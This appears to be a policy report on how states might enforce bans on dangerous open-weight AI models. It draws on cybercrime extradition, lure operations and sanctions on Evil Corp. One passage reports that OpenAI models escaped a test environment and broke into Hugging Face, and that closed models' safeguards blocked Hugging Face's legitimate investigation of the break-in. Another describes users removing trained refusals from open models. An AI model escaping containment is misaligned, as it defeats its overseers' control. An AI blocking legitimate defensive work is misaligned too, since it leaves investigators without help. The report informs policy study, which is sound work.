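# Enforcing rules on dangerous AI model weights when some states will not cooperate

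## Model weights, safe-haven states and the reach of law

A trained artificial intelligence model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. A government that considers a model dangerous can forbid companies to publish its weights, run it for customers or use it. But the government's police and courts work only inside its own borders, and anyone who has downloaded the file can copy it without limit. Such a rule is hardest to enforce when the developer, or the company that runs the model for others, is in a state that will not help. Governments have dealt with a similar problem for decades in cybercrime and illicit finance, where they have tried arresting suspects abroad, imposing financial sanctions and seizing servers.

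Hacking is the danger with the clearest evidence so far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai lets anyone download. The test used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working one-click exploits (attack programs) for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

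### Open and closed weights

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training, over weeks of computing, until the model's output is useful. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define the model's behaviour. Training costs a great deal and running the finished model costs far less, so anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power has most of what the developer paid for.

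The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets users query the model over the internet, so it can monitor traffic, ban customers, add filters or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines open-weight models as ones whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the recipe for the training data. The weights are enough for outsiders to run, alter or misuse these models, but not to rebuild them from scratch.

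Nobody can recall published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from a single website when the paper was written. If OpenAI stopped distributing that model, every copy already downloaded would still work.

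Users can also remove the safeguards. Some are separate programs that screen questions and answers, which a person running the model at home can leave out. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the weights, which further training can undo. Casper and colleagues report that users have done this to thousands of text models in circulation. They conclude that users can strip the safeguards from any model with enough effort, so technical protection can at best make removal onerous. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better in some tests, particularly for biology, though one attempt on gpt-oss failed. Nobody has yet settled whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

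Licence terms add little. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it.

### The links between a chip and a user

Several companies stand between the chips that train a model and the person who uses it, and some government can enforce rules on each of them. Suppose a company in Country A trains Heron, a model that writes attack programs for web browsers. A model repository (a website where people download weights) stores the file in Country B. A hosting company in Country C loads Heron onto its servers and sells access to a customer in Country D, which has banned the model.

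Heron's developer first needed compute, the processing power of many specialised chips. Country A can order data centres on its soil to refuse the training job. Country D can influence the training only if the chips, or the firm that rents them out, depend on suppliers in D or in a country that agrees with it. American chip controls follow this reasoning. Restricting access to chips works best before training, because Heron's users need far fewer chips than its developer did.

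The developer is the obvious party to punish. Country A can inspect the company, fine it or prosecute its managers. Country D can reach only what the developer keeps in D or sends there, such as an office, a bank balance, paying customers or a visiting manager.

The next stage is release, the last point at which the weights can be fully controlled, barring theft. Until the developer publishes them, one company holds the file and one government can order it to keep the file private. This period can be brief. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced in August 2026 that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety and security controls.

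After release, Country B can order the repository to delete Heron. In practice, the central repository is Hugging Face, which is run by an American company and held more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025. Deletion makes a model harder to find, but copies remain on private machines, and anyone who has one can upload it elsewhere under another name. Open models also tend to pass through many developers, often in several jurisdictions, who each change the model a little. Casper and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to say who is accountable for harm caused by a modified version.

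Country C can order the hosting company to stop serving Heron. Such an order matters because the strongest open models are too large to run on an ordinary computer, so many users rent access. A host can also identify its customers and monitor what they do, much as a closed developer can. However, a competitor in a fifth country can load the same weights and take over the customers.

Country D partly controls payment, since it can forbid its own banks and card companies to deal with the host. But the amounts are small and easy to miss. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack on a corporate network would cost $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, at the developers' advertised prices. A customer who runs Heron on private hardware doesn't pay a host.

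That leaves the end user, whom Country D can search, arrest and try. But Country D has to find the user first, and a person who runs the model privately leaves no record with any supplier. Private use is also getting easier. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best models within a year.

Country D, the only state in the example that objects to Heron, can therefore directly compel only the user and some of the payment firms. For everything else, it needs help from A, B or C, or leverage over a company in one of those countries.

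### Prescribing, enforcing and extraditing

*Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020) divides a state's competence over people and events abroad into prescription (making rules), adjudication (applying them in court) and enforcement (carrying them out). International law leaves states considerable room to prescribe, so Country D's parliament may make it a crime for anyone, anywhere, to supply Heron to D's residents.

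Enforcement is far more restricted. Without consent or a treaty, D's officers may not make arrests, serve summonses or conduct police investigations in Country A. Country A's courts are unlikely to help, because courts generally decline to enforce other states' public law. Judges in common-law countries, for instance, have long refused to collect foreign taxes, and would be similarly reluctant to enforce a foreign regulator's fine.

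Country D can still act at home by restricting what the target needs from it, such as access to its banks, market or technology. Sanctions and export controls work this way, and they need no other state's permission. Alternatively, Country D can ask another state to act, which can bring quick results if that state is willing. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Finnish authorities detained Peter Stokes, a 19-year-old alleged member of the hacking group Scattered Spider, in April 2026, and that the United States had custody of him by early July.

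The Stokes case was an extradition, the formal surrender of a person by one state to another for prosecution or punishment. Extradition is normally based on a treaty. In 2010, the United States had extradition treaties with over a hundred countries, but none with many others (Garcia and Doyle, 2010, *Extradition To and From the United States*). Some states will surrender a suspect as a courtesy without a treaty, but no state is obliged to do so.

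Even where an extradition treaty exists, it covers only certain crimes. Older treaties list them. Newer ones instead require dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a serious crime in both countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Abridged Sketch of Extradition To and From the United States*. A list can miss offences that develop after the treaty is negotiated. Congress noted in the U.S. Code (2022) that many treaties name "kidnapping", but that the United States did not read the word to include abduction by a parent, because American law had not yet developed that offence when diplomats negotiated the treaties. An offence of publishing dangerous model weights would also be newer than any of these lists.

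Dual criminality does not help much either while Country A permits what Country D forbids. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues compared the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no common standard for when a developer may release an advanced model openly. A prosecutor in Country D might do better to charge Heron's developer with assisting computer intrusion, since hacking is a crime in most places. That charge would probably require proof that the developer meant to help particular attackers or knew it was doing so, and a company that publishes a general-purpose model worldwide can usually deny both.

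Nationality is a further obstacle, and it may be decisive when a developer is in their own country. Many states' constitutions, statutes or treaties let them refuse to extradite their own citizens, and they do refuse. The United States is unusually willing to extradite its citizens. *Extradition of U.S. Citizens*, a Congressional Research Service report, discusses the case of Knotek, an American wanted by the Czech Republic. The old treaty with Czechoslovakia did not oblige either side to hand over its citizens, but a 1990 American statute allows the government to do so anyway, and a federal appeals court rejected Knotek's argument that the statute was unconstitutional. States that refuse extradition sometimes offer to try the suspect themselves, but this would not help with Heron's developer, because publishing Heron is legal in Country A.

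Extradition also moves only people. It has no effect on a company's servers, or on the file.

### Three kinds of safe haven

A safe-haven state is one that cannot or will not enforce a given foreign rule against people or companies on its territory. This definition covers three quite different situations.

Some states would help enforce the rules but lack the capacity. They may have few investigators who can trace a server, or no statute that covers the conduct. Money, training and joint operations are sensible remedies in these cases, and threats are mostly ineffective.

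Other states have the laws and police to act against offenders but leave them alone as long as the victims are foreigners. Ransomware gangs have operated on these terms for years. The conduct is also a crime in the haven, so the dual criminality test is often met on paper, but the authorities are unwilling to act. This protection is informal, and officials can withdraw it when an offender becomes a nuisance or another government offers something in return.

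A state may also regard the developer as a lawful business and a national asset. For AI this seems the most important case, because the companies that train strong models are large, visible and mostly welcome where they are. In China, the leading example, Uren says the government has promoted AI as a global public good and companies publish weights partly to win acceptance overseas. A country that issued an arrest warrant for a developer there would be accusing someone of doing what their own government encourages, and that government would probably respond with a diplomatic protest. China's attitude could change. By July 2026 Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on open-weight models, and Uren expected it to grow uncomfortable with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

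These descriptions apply to a state only in relation to a particular rule. A government may extradite hackers promptly but refuse to act against an AI company. The United States prosecutes cybercriminals all over the world, yet OpenAI and Amazon have both published weights from within the country. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If the European Union outlawed such releases, the United States would be a safe haven for Amazon.

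A state can have good reasons for refusing to cooperate. It may never have agreed to the rule or helped write it. At the Paris summit on AI in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed a declaration that favoured open-source AI for the public, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Open models are also useful in places that commercial developers neglect. Mozilla gives the examples of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal.

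Open-weight models are also useful for security. In July 2026 OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Uren, Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Governments may also question the motives behind proposals to ban such models. Uren reports a claim from a source close to the Trump administration that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

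None of this protects the people whose browsers Heron attacks, and a country that never consented to a rule can still be the source of another country's losses. But asking that country to enforce the rule will often mean asking it to adopt a contested policy, which is harder to get than help catching a thief.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The strongest hacking abilities have so far appeared first in closed models, whose developers can restrict access, and some months later in models that anyone can download. A government has those months to put a control in place before the ability can no longer be withdrawn.

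In July 2026 AISI estimated the gap between open-weight and closed models at hacking to be four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also thinks its methods slightly understate what open models can do.

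The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. CAISI found that it matched a closed model from February 2026 in hacking ability and one from December 2025 in overall ability, putting it about four and six months behind, respectively.

More recent figures run from the top of the British range to well below it. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) scored GLM-5.3, by then the leading open-weight model for hacking, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general ability and found a much shorter lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind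 on 1 December. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, and by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro's had reached 93 days. Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability averaged four months over the first part of 2026.

Some of the spread comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This is probably because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they can see. A single figure can also hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. For example, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 gained full control of the target program in none of 41 attempts, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20.

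For enforcement, when an open model crosses a dangerous threshold matters more than when it catches up overall. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and called it the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. It limited access to selected defenders, who used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build such exploits too. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so they have an interest in the comparison. But their finding is consistent with Barry's longer gap, since a model can acquire a particular skill while it still scores below the model that had it first.

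For planning, four to seven months still looks like a fair estimate of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking, and two or three months a prudent estimate for general ability. Few legal processes are that fast. The Stokes extradition, with a cooperative state and an ordinary hacking charge, took between two and three months, and a contested case can take years. A government that waits for a dangerous open-weight model before it drafts a rule will almost certainly be late. To be in time, it would have to act on what closed models can already do. It could gain some time by testing closed models before their public release, because these estimates all start when a closed model becomes available to customers.

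A second, less certain interval follows release. Epoch AI found in 2025 that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within about a year. If that holds, and open weights arrive four to seven months after the frontier model, then for perhaps five to eight months after their release most people who want the new ability will still need a host or a rack of expensive chips. During that period, orders against hosting companies and limits on compute can reduce use, though they cannot get the weights back.

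## Russian hackers, a Huawei executive and the limits of extradition

The United States has been arresting foreign hackers since at least 2000. Many of the people it wants live in Russia, whose constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens. American prosecutors can charge suspects who live there, but normally can't try them until they leave the country.

### Charges without an arrest

In June 2014 American prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a 30-year-old from Anapa in Russia, with running GameOver Zeus, a botnet, or network of infected computers, that stole banking passwords. Security researchers estimated that it included between 500,000 and 1 million computers, and the FBI put the losses at more than $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. The department announced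 the charges together with an operation against the botnet. Court orders allowed the FBI to redirect the infected machines to substitute servers, and police in more than ten other countries helped. Bogachev was fighting for control of the network within hours and lost it after about sixty hours, according to *Nowhere to Hide* (D’Urso, 2021), an Oxford thesis on how the United States gets custody of foreign hackers.

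None of this required Bogachev's arrest. In 2015, the American government offered up to $3 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reward Announced for Cyber Fugitive*. He was still at large in 2021.

The indictment was still useful because it made his identity public and made it dangerous for him to travel to any country that extradites to the United States. But a suspect who knows about an indictment can stay at home, so prosecutors who hope that a suspect will travel usually file it under seal.

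A public charge may also help the suspect's government to recruit him. Bogachev had used the botnet to look for material on Georgian intelligence officers and, during the Russian invasion of Crimea, to search Ukrainian computers for useful information. Investigators found no specific link to the Russian state, though John Carlin, a former American assistant attorney general, thought he appeared to be an intelligence asset. D'Urso warns that some governments would respond to news of a charge by warning the hacker or recruiting him.

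### Arrests on holiday

Roman Seleznev, the son of a Russian member of parliament, stole card numbers from more than 500 American businesses, many of them small restaurants. For years he used contacts in the FSB, Russia's security service, to stay ahead of investigators, according to Krebs on Security (2024). In July 2014 he was on holiday in the Maldives, which had no extradition treaty with the United States and which East European criminals considered safe.

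American officials negotiated with the Maldivian government instead. Local police told Seleznev he had to leave on the next available flight, which was a US Secret Service jet bound for Guam, an American territory. According to the Maldives Independent's *Russian's arrest in Maldives lawful, rules US court*, the home ministry said it had expelled him after due process in response to an Interpol red notice, a request to police worldwide to find a wanted person. Russia's foreign ministry called his removal a "de facto kidnapping" in a statement quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russian Lawmaker's Son to Be Extradited to Seattle*.

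American courts will usually try a defendant regardless of how he was brought before them. In 1886 the Supreme Court upheld the trial of a man whom an American officer had abducted from Peru. The Ninth Circuit (2017), a federal appeals court, noted that this doctrine applies even when the US government took part in the abduction and an extradition treaty was in force. In *USA v. Roman Seleznev* (2019), the same court considered two exceptions, for breaches of an extradition treaty and for "shocking and outrageous" conduct by officials. It found that the agents could not have broken a treaty that did not exist, so the lack of a treaty, which had made the Maldives look safe, deprived Seleznev of one of his few arguments. It also found that the Maldivian authorities had approved the arrest and cooperated.

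He was sentenced in 2017 to 27 years in prison for crimes that caused more than $169 million in losses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cyber-Criminal Sentenced to 27 Years in Prison for Hacking*. His laptop alone held 1.7 million stolen card numbers. Prosecutors had opened the case in 2011, but his arrest took years, and he kept hacking businesses until October 2013.

A suspect may spend only a few days in a cooperating country, so American prosecutors often ask for a provisional arrest and send the full extradition request later. Investigators were watching the social media accounts of Vadim Polyakov's friends when one friend posted a photograph from a Spanish beach that showed an unidentified person's foot. They called the hotel, which confirmed that Polyakov, who resold stolen event tickets, was a guest. Spanish police arrested him within 24 hours, and Spain extradited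 him eight months later.

### Prisoner exchanges

Seleznev served ten years of his sentence. On 1 August 2024 the United States returned him to Russia in an exchange that freed 24 prisoners, including the American reporter Evan Gershkovich. He was one of three men freed from US prisons, according to American officials cited in CBS News' *Biden hails prisoner swap freeing Americans from Russia*. Another was Vladislav Klyushin, whose group hacked companies and traded shares on what it found, a scheme prosecutors valued at $93 million. Swiss police had arrested him as he was about to board a helicopter to a ski resort. He went home less than a year after an American judge sentenced him to nine years.

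The releases were conditional. Under Seleznev's commutation, a U.S. Department of Justice document, a president can reinstate the whole sentence if Seleznev breaks the terms. In practice, he could be sent back to prison only if he left Russia again.

Alexander Vinnik, another Russian, helped to run BTC-e, a cryptocurrency exchange that criminals used to launder money. Greek police arrested him in July 2017, while he was on holiday there, at the request of the United States. France and Russia then requested his extradition too. According to D'Urso, governments use rival requests, diplomatic pressure and bribery to try to rescue their hackers from third countries. Greece sent Vinnik first to France, where a court convicted him of money laundering, and he did not reach the United States until August 2022. He pleaded guilty in 2024, and the United States released him in February 2025 in exchange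 for Marc Fogel, an American teacher.

These exchanges make an arrest less valuable, but not worthless. Seleznev spent ten years in custody and Vinnik more than seven, and neither could run his business during that time. But the exchanges give a government that wants its hackers back a reason to imprison foreigners.

### Lures

If a suspect doesn't plan to travel, police can try to give them a reason to. In a lure operation, undercover officers offer a job, a deal or a romance that requires a trip to a country where the suspect can be arrested. Cezar Butu, a Romanian who stole payment card data, flew to the United States to visit a waitress he had been flirting with online, and Secret Service agents arrested him when he landed. Xiang Li sold pirated engineering and defence software from Chengdu, in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. Agents posed as customers, proposed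 a business partnership and arrested him on Saipan, an American island in the Pacific.

Lures also help prove who committed the crime. Investigators often know which computer launched an attack but not who was using it. Someone who arrives for a meeting about the crime, perhaps carrying the stolen files, cannot easily claim to be the wrong person.

D'Urso interviewed 81 American prosecutors and agents. Nineteen said they were more willing to use lures against hackers than against other international criminals, six disagreed, and the rest made no comparison. The American government keeps no data that could settle the question. The officials' account is more credible because they had reasons to play down a practice that annoys other governments. D'Urso found no case of American officers entering another country to seize a hacker by force.

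Lawyers disagree about whether lures are legal under international law. One objection is that they violate sovereignty, because the police carry out part of the deception on another state's territory. Defenders reply that the suspect travels voluntarily, an argument that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted in a war crimes case. Another objection is that the suspect loses the extradition hearing, where a judge would examine the request before the suspect was sent abroad. Defenders say that extradition exists for the benefit of states, and that a fair trial afterwards protects the accused. The loss of the hearing seems the more serious problem, because police may use a lure precisely when they are unsure who the suspect is. National courts also differ. A senior English barrister told D'Urso that a defendant in Britain would certainly argue that a lure was an abuse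 of process, though the judge would not necessarily stop the trial.

D'Urso proposes five conditions for a lure:

- The police have no workable and less intrusive way to get custody.
- The threat is significant and imminent, which includes crimes still in progress.
- The suspect appears to have acted for private gain.
- The police do not entrap or coerce the suspect.
- The suspect gets a fair trial, with help from their own consulate.

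The conditions are voluntary, and governments would have to enforce them on themselves. D'Urso tested the conditions on six American lures. One clearly failed to meet them, because the actual losses were only $1.5 million, and another was doubtful. Neither operation had gone through the Justice Department's review. The first was a state rather than federal prosecution, and officials did not classify the second as a lure because the suspect had chosen the destination.

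### The share of crimes that lead to arrest

Most hackers never face arrest or extradition. Third Way, a think tank, compared arrests with reported incidents in American government data and found that fewer than 1% of incidents led to an arrest (Peters and Jordan, 2019, *Countering the Cyber Enforcement Gap*). D'Urso puts the figure at three in every 1,000.

Other counts give very different results. In a United Nations survey, six countries, mostly in Europe, together recorded about 25 suspects for every 100 offences of illegal access and computer fraud or forgery. In England and Wales, the national statistics office put the number of computer misuse offences at more than 1.2 million in the year to March 2018. There were fewer than 50 convictions under the Computer Misuse Act in 2017, or less than one for every 24,000 offences.

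The rates differ largely because the studies counted different things. Many suspects are never convicted, and victims report only a fraction of crimes to the police. All these rates also understate the risk to a prolific criminal, since one arrest can account for hundreds of incidents, as Seleznev's did. Even so, a hacker in an uncooperative country can reasonably expect to stay free. Wilde and Landi (2024), in *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime*, argue that Western police have responded by focusing on disrupting criminals' computers, and that they still seek arrests but rarely make them.

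### Scattered Spider

Hackers who live in cooperating countries are much more likely to be prosecuted. American prosecutors attribute more than 100 network intrusions and over $100 million in ransom payments to Scattered Spider, the group to which Peter Stokes allegedly belonged. Spanish police arrested Tyler Buchanan, a British member of the group, in 2024, and Spain extradited him to the United States, where he pleaded guilty in April 2026. In July 2026 a British court sentenced Thalha Jubair, 20, and Owen Flowers, 18, to five and a half years each for breaking into Transport for London's network in 2024.

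Police did not have to lure these defendants, and no government offered to exchange prisoners for them, but the arrests were still slow. The group was already notorious in 2023 after attacking two American casino companies. The members' age was one reason for the delay. Uren cites Allison Nixon, an expert on young hackers, who says the FBI waits until suspects turn 18 because there is no federal juvenile system.

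The arrests may have a large effect if two to four people organised most of the attacks, as several security firms believed in 2025. Uren hopes the arrests will quiet the group for a while, but it is too early to measure their effect.

### Meng Wanzhou

In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou at Vancouver airport at the request of the United States. She was the chief financial officer of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and the daughter of its founder. American prosecutors accused her of misleading HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran, which put the bank at risk of breaking American sanctions. Nine days after her arrest, China detained two Canadians, the former diplomat Michael Kovrig and the businessman Michael Spavor.

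The request had a solid legal basis. Canada had an extradition treaty with the United States, and nobody doubted who Meng was or where she lived. In May 2020 a Canadian judge ruled that the case met the dual criminality test. Canada did not have the same sanctions on Iran, but deceiving a bank is fraud in both countries. According to D'Urso, prosecutors also charge hackers with older offences such as fraud when the other country has no matching computer crime law.

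Meng nevertheless spent almost three years on bail in Vancouver while she fought extradition. In September 2021 American prosecutors agreed to defer the charges and eventually drop them, and she accepted a statement of facts about her dealings with the bank. She flew home without a trial, and China released Kovrig and Spavor the same day. Beijing denied that the cases were connected, but the timing makes that hard to believe.

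Russia also bargained for Seleznev and Vinnik, so executives are not the only people a major power will try to protect. But stealing card numbers is a crime almost everywhere, and a government can abandon a thief without embarrassment. Meng was a senior officer of a company that China considered a national success. China saw her arrest as an attack on its industry and retaliated within days.

The retaliation fell mainly on Canada, which had only answered a treaty partner's request. Any country that receives a similar request for an AI executive will have to consider the safety of its own citizens in China. The arrest also did little to stop Huawei, which could operate without its chief financial officer, whereas Seleznev's business depended on him.

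### Whom arrest could reach in AI

The managers of a large AI company are easier to find than Bogachev. Their names are public, and some probably travel to attend conferences and meet customers. Country D, which has banned the attack-writing model Heron, might therefore wait until one of Heron's developers visits a friendly state.

The charge would still have to pass the dual criminality test, which is seldom difficult for hacking. By 2021, 66 countries had joined the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, and 152 had used it as a guide or source for their own laws. D'Urso concluded that the extradition of hackers often fails for lack of political will but rarely for lack of laws. Both the laws and the political will are missing for the publication of model weights, so Country D would have to base the charge on a familiar offence, as American prosecutors did with Meng, and persuade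 the friendly state to accept the risk of retaliation.

A lure would be hard to justify under D'Urso's conditions. D'Urso favours lures when an arrest can stop a crime in progress, and advises patience once the crime is over. After Heron's weights are public, arresting the developer would not disable any copies. It might deter the company from releasing the next model, but an executive who feared arrest could instead stay in Country A and keep publishing.

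Arrest could work better against individuals who remove a model's safeguards and upload the result. They may live in countries that cooperate with Country D, and most have no government that would retaliate on their behalf. D would still have to identify them and find a law in their country that covers what they did.

A state that enforces the rule can prosecute a model repository's staff if they live there. The United States, for example, could prosecute Hugging Face employees who defied a court order to delete a file, but it would rarely need to, because a company with assets and customers has good reasons to obey. Vinnik's case is a limited precedent for charging people who run a service that criminals use, because he admitted to conspiring to launder money, whereas the staff of a site with hundreds of thousands of models usually cannot know which ones attackers prefer. Criminal charges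 make more sense against an operator who has received clear notice and ignores it, but such a person would probably move to a safe haven first.

The most promising targets are users who commit crimes with the model. Breaking into a company's network with Heron is ordinary computer intrusion, so Country D needs no new law to prosecute it. Even if the user ran the model privately, the attack may have left evidence on the victim's network. Whether the police can act on that evidence depends mostly on where the user lives or goes on holiday. People who only keep a copy of Heron leave no such evidence, and the police would probably find the file only while searching their computer for something else.

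## Sanctions on Evil Corp

Governments can also target the income of people they cannot arrest. The United States never caught Evgeniy Bogachev, but it added him to its sanctions list in December 2016. Three years later it listed one of his former associates, Maksim Yakubets, together with Evil Corp, the Moscow gang Yakubets led.

Yakubets brought his father, brother and cousins into the gang. *Evil Corp* (2024), a paper by Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), reports that the gang extorted at least $300 million. The gang began in 2014 with Dridex, a program that stole banking passwords, and in 2017 added ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Before 2019, Russian intelligence also gave the gang hacking and spying tasks against NATO countries.

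The American order of December 2019 covered 17 people and seven entities, including people who moved the gang's money, according to Willkie's *OFAC designates Russia-based cybercriminal group* (2019). The United States also charged two members and offered up to $5 million for help catching Yakubets. He stayed in Russia, where his father-in-law, a former FSB official, provided security for senior members and made sure the Russian authorities left them alone.

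### Who has to obey a designation

A sanctions designation freezes a named person's assets and forbids others to do business with that person. The freeze rarely matters to Russian hackers. British officials concede that most of the hackers they sanction have no assets in the UK and no plans to go there, according to Computer Weekly's *Effective cyber sanctions require a joined-up approach, says Rusi*. The ban matters more, because it applies to the people who would otherwise pay the gang.

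Suppose Evil Corp locks the files of an American hospital. The hospital might hire one firm to investigate the attack and another to negotiate, claim the ransom from its insurer, and buy cryptocurrency through an exchange. If the money reaches a sanctioned person, the hospital and all these companies may be liable. The *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021), published by the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, sets out the American rules. Civil liability is strict, so OFAC can penalize a company even if it had no reason to know who would receive the money. Foreign companies also break the rules if they cause an American company to make a forbidden payment.

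A victim can apply for a licence to pay, but OFAC's default is to refuse. It is more lenient towards victims who had taken sensible precautions, such as keeping offline backups, and who report the attack quickly and cooperate with the police. These victims are more likely to get a private letter than a fine. The advisory therefore gives victims a reason to contact the authorities before a negotiator.

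British law works in much the same way. It binds British people and companies everywhere, and anyone else for what they do in the UK. OFSI, the Treasury office that enforces British financial sanctions, can impose a civil penalty of up to £1 million or half the value of the payment, whichever is greater, according to its *Financial sanctions guidance for ransomware* (2024). It considers ransom payments unlikely to qualify for a licence. A criminal conviction can bring up to seven years in prison.

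None of this needs Russia's help. It does require the hospital and its advisers to know that they are dealing with Evil Corp.

### New names for the same gang

Evil Corp responded by hiding its identity. It stopped using Dridex and in mid-2020 began attacking companies with new ransomware, WastedLocker, but investigators still traced it to the gang. In October 2020 OFAC published the first version of its advisory. *To HADES and Back* (2022), by the security company Mandiant, reports that WastedLocker attacks then stopped and several closely related programs appeared in quick succession. Mandiant took this as a sign that the gang was having trouble getting paid once victims could connect its software to its name.

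The new programs included Hades, Phoenix Locker, PayloadBIN and Macaw. Pirozzi, Terefos and Weizman, of the security company SentinelOne, found that these programs shared much of their code with one another and with WastedLocker. But analysts disagreed about how Evil Corp was operating by then, and a negotiator with a few days to advise a client could hardly have been more certain.

The gang was already under American sanctions when it collected $40 million from a victim under one of the new names, Phoenix Locker. This was the largest ransom on record at the time.

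New ransomware was expensive for Evil Corp to write, and researchers kept recognising it as the group's work. By 2022, hackers whom Mandiant linked to Evil Corp had switched to LockBit, which its developers rented to many criminals, known as affiliates, for a share of each ransom. The switch saved the cost of developing software and made Evil Corp's attacks look much like those of other affiliates. To tell them apart, an investigator had to know how the hackers had first got into the network.

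The NCA confirmed Evil Corp's connection to LockBit after it obtained data from LockBit's systems. Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, Yakubets' deputy, had been a LockBit affiliate. He made more than 60 versions of the program and tried to extort over $100 million, according to Arete's *Recent Sanctions Reveal LockBit and Evil Corp Links*.

On 1 October 2024 Britain sanctioned 16 people connected to Evil Corp, nine of whom had been on the American sanctions list since 2019. The United States added seven people and two entities to its list the same day, and Australia sanctioned three Russians. The UK government acknowledged in *UK sanctions members of notorious ‘Evil Corp’ cyber-crime gang* that people linked to the gang had kept working since 2019 and used different ransomware to evade sanctions.

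### The National Crime Agency's account

The National Crime Agency (NCA) nevertheless considers the 2019 measures a success. According to its *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024), the measures damaged the gang's brand and made it harder for the gang to collect ransoms. Members became suspicious of one another, abandoned online accounts and restricted their movements. The gang switched from attacking large numbers of victims to targeting a few rich ones. James Babbage, a senior NCA official, said the harm attributed to the group had fallen significantly.

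This account comes from the NCA, an enforcement agency that had itself supported the American action in 2019, and it published no figures for the gang's income before and after. The fall in attributed harm is also hard to interpret, because a gang that disguises its attacks will have fewer attributed to it even if it does as much damage as before.

The gang was under other pressures too. The criminal charges and the reward came on the same day as the sanctions. Yakubets had also been falling out with another leading member, Igor Turashev, since mid-2019, and the gang eventually split. The NCA says the December measures made this existing quarrel worse.

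Mandiant's evidence is more persuasive because it comes from outside government and concerns something the gang did. A gang would probably not keep abandoning ransomware that worked unless being identified was costing it money. Mandiant also found that some negotiators refused to handle payments to sanctioned groups. The sanctions almost certainly reduced Evil Corp's income, but nobody has shown by how much.

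### What practitioners saw

In February 2025 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank on defence and security, held an online workshop to ask people who deal with these sanctions whether they work. The 35 specialists came from Britain, the United States and Canada, and included negotiators, payment brokers, lawyers, police and officials. *UK’s Ransomware Sanctions* (MacColl, Mott and Saiz, 2025) reports the discussion without naming the speakers.

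The participants broadly agreed that sanctions had made criminals more distrustful of ransomware services and made it harder for some individuals to collect and launder ransoms. If a gang's leader is sanctioned, victims may conclude that they cannot pay the gang at all, since part of any ransom would probably go to that person. One participant argued that the leading members of three sanctioned groups, including Evil Corp, had never regained their influence.

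Several participants said the checks also helped by making victims think twice before paying. But participants thought sanctions had helped to split the market into smaller gangs and lone hackers, which was bad for victims because these attackers are less likely to supply a working key after payment and more willing to use aggressive threats.

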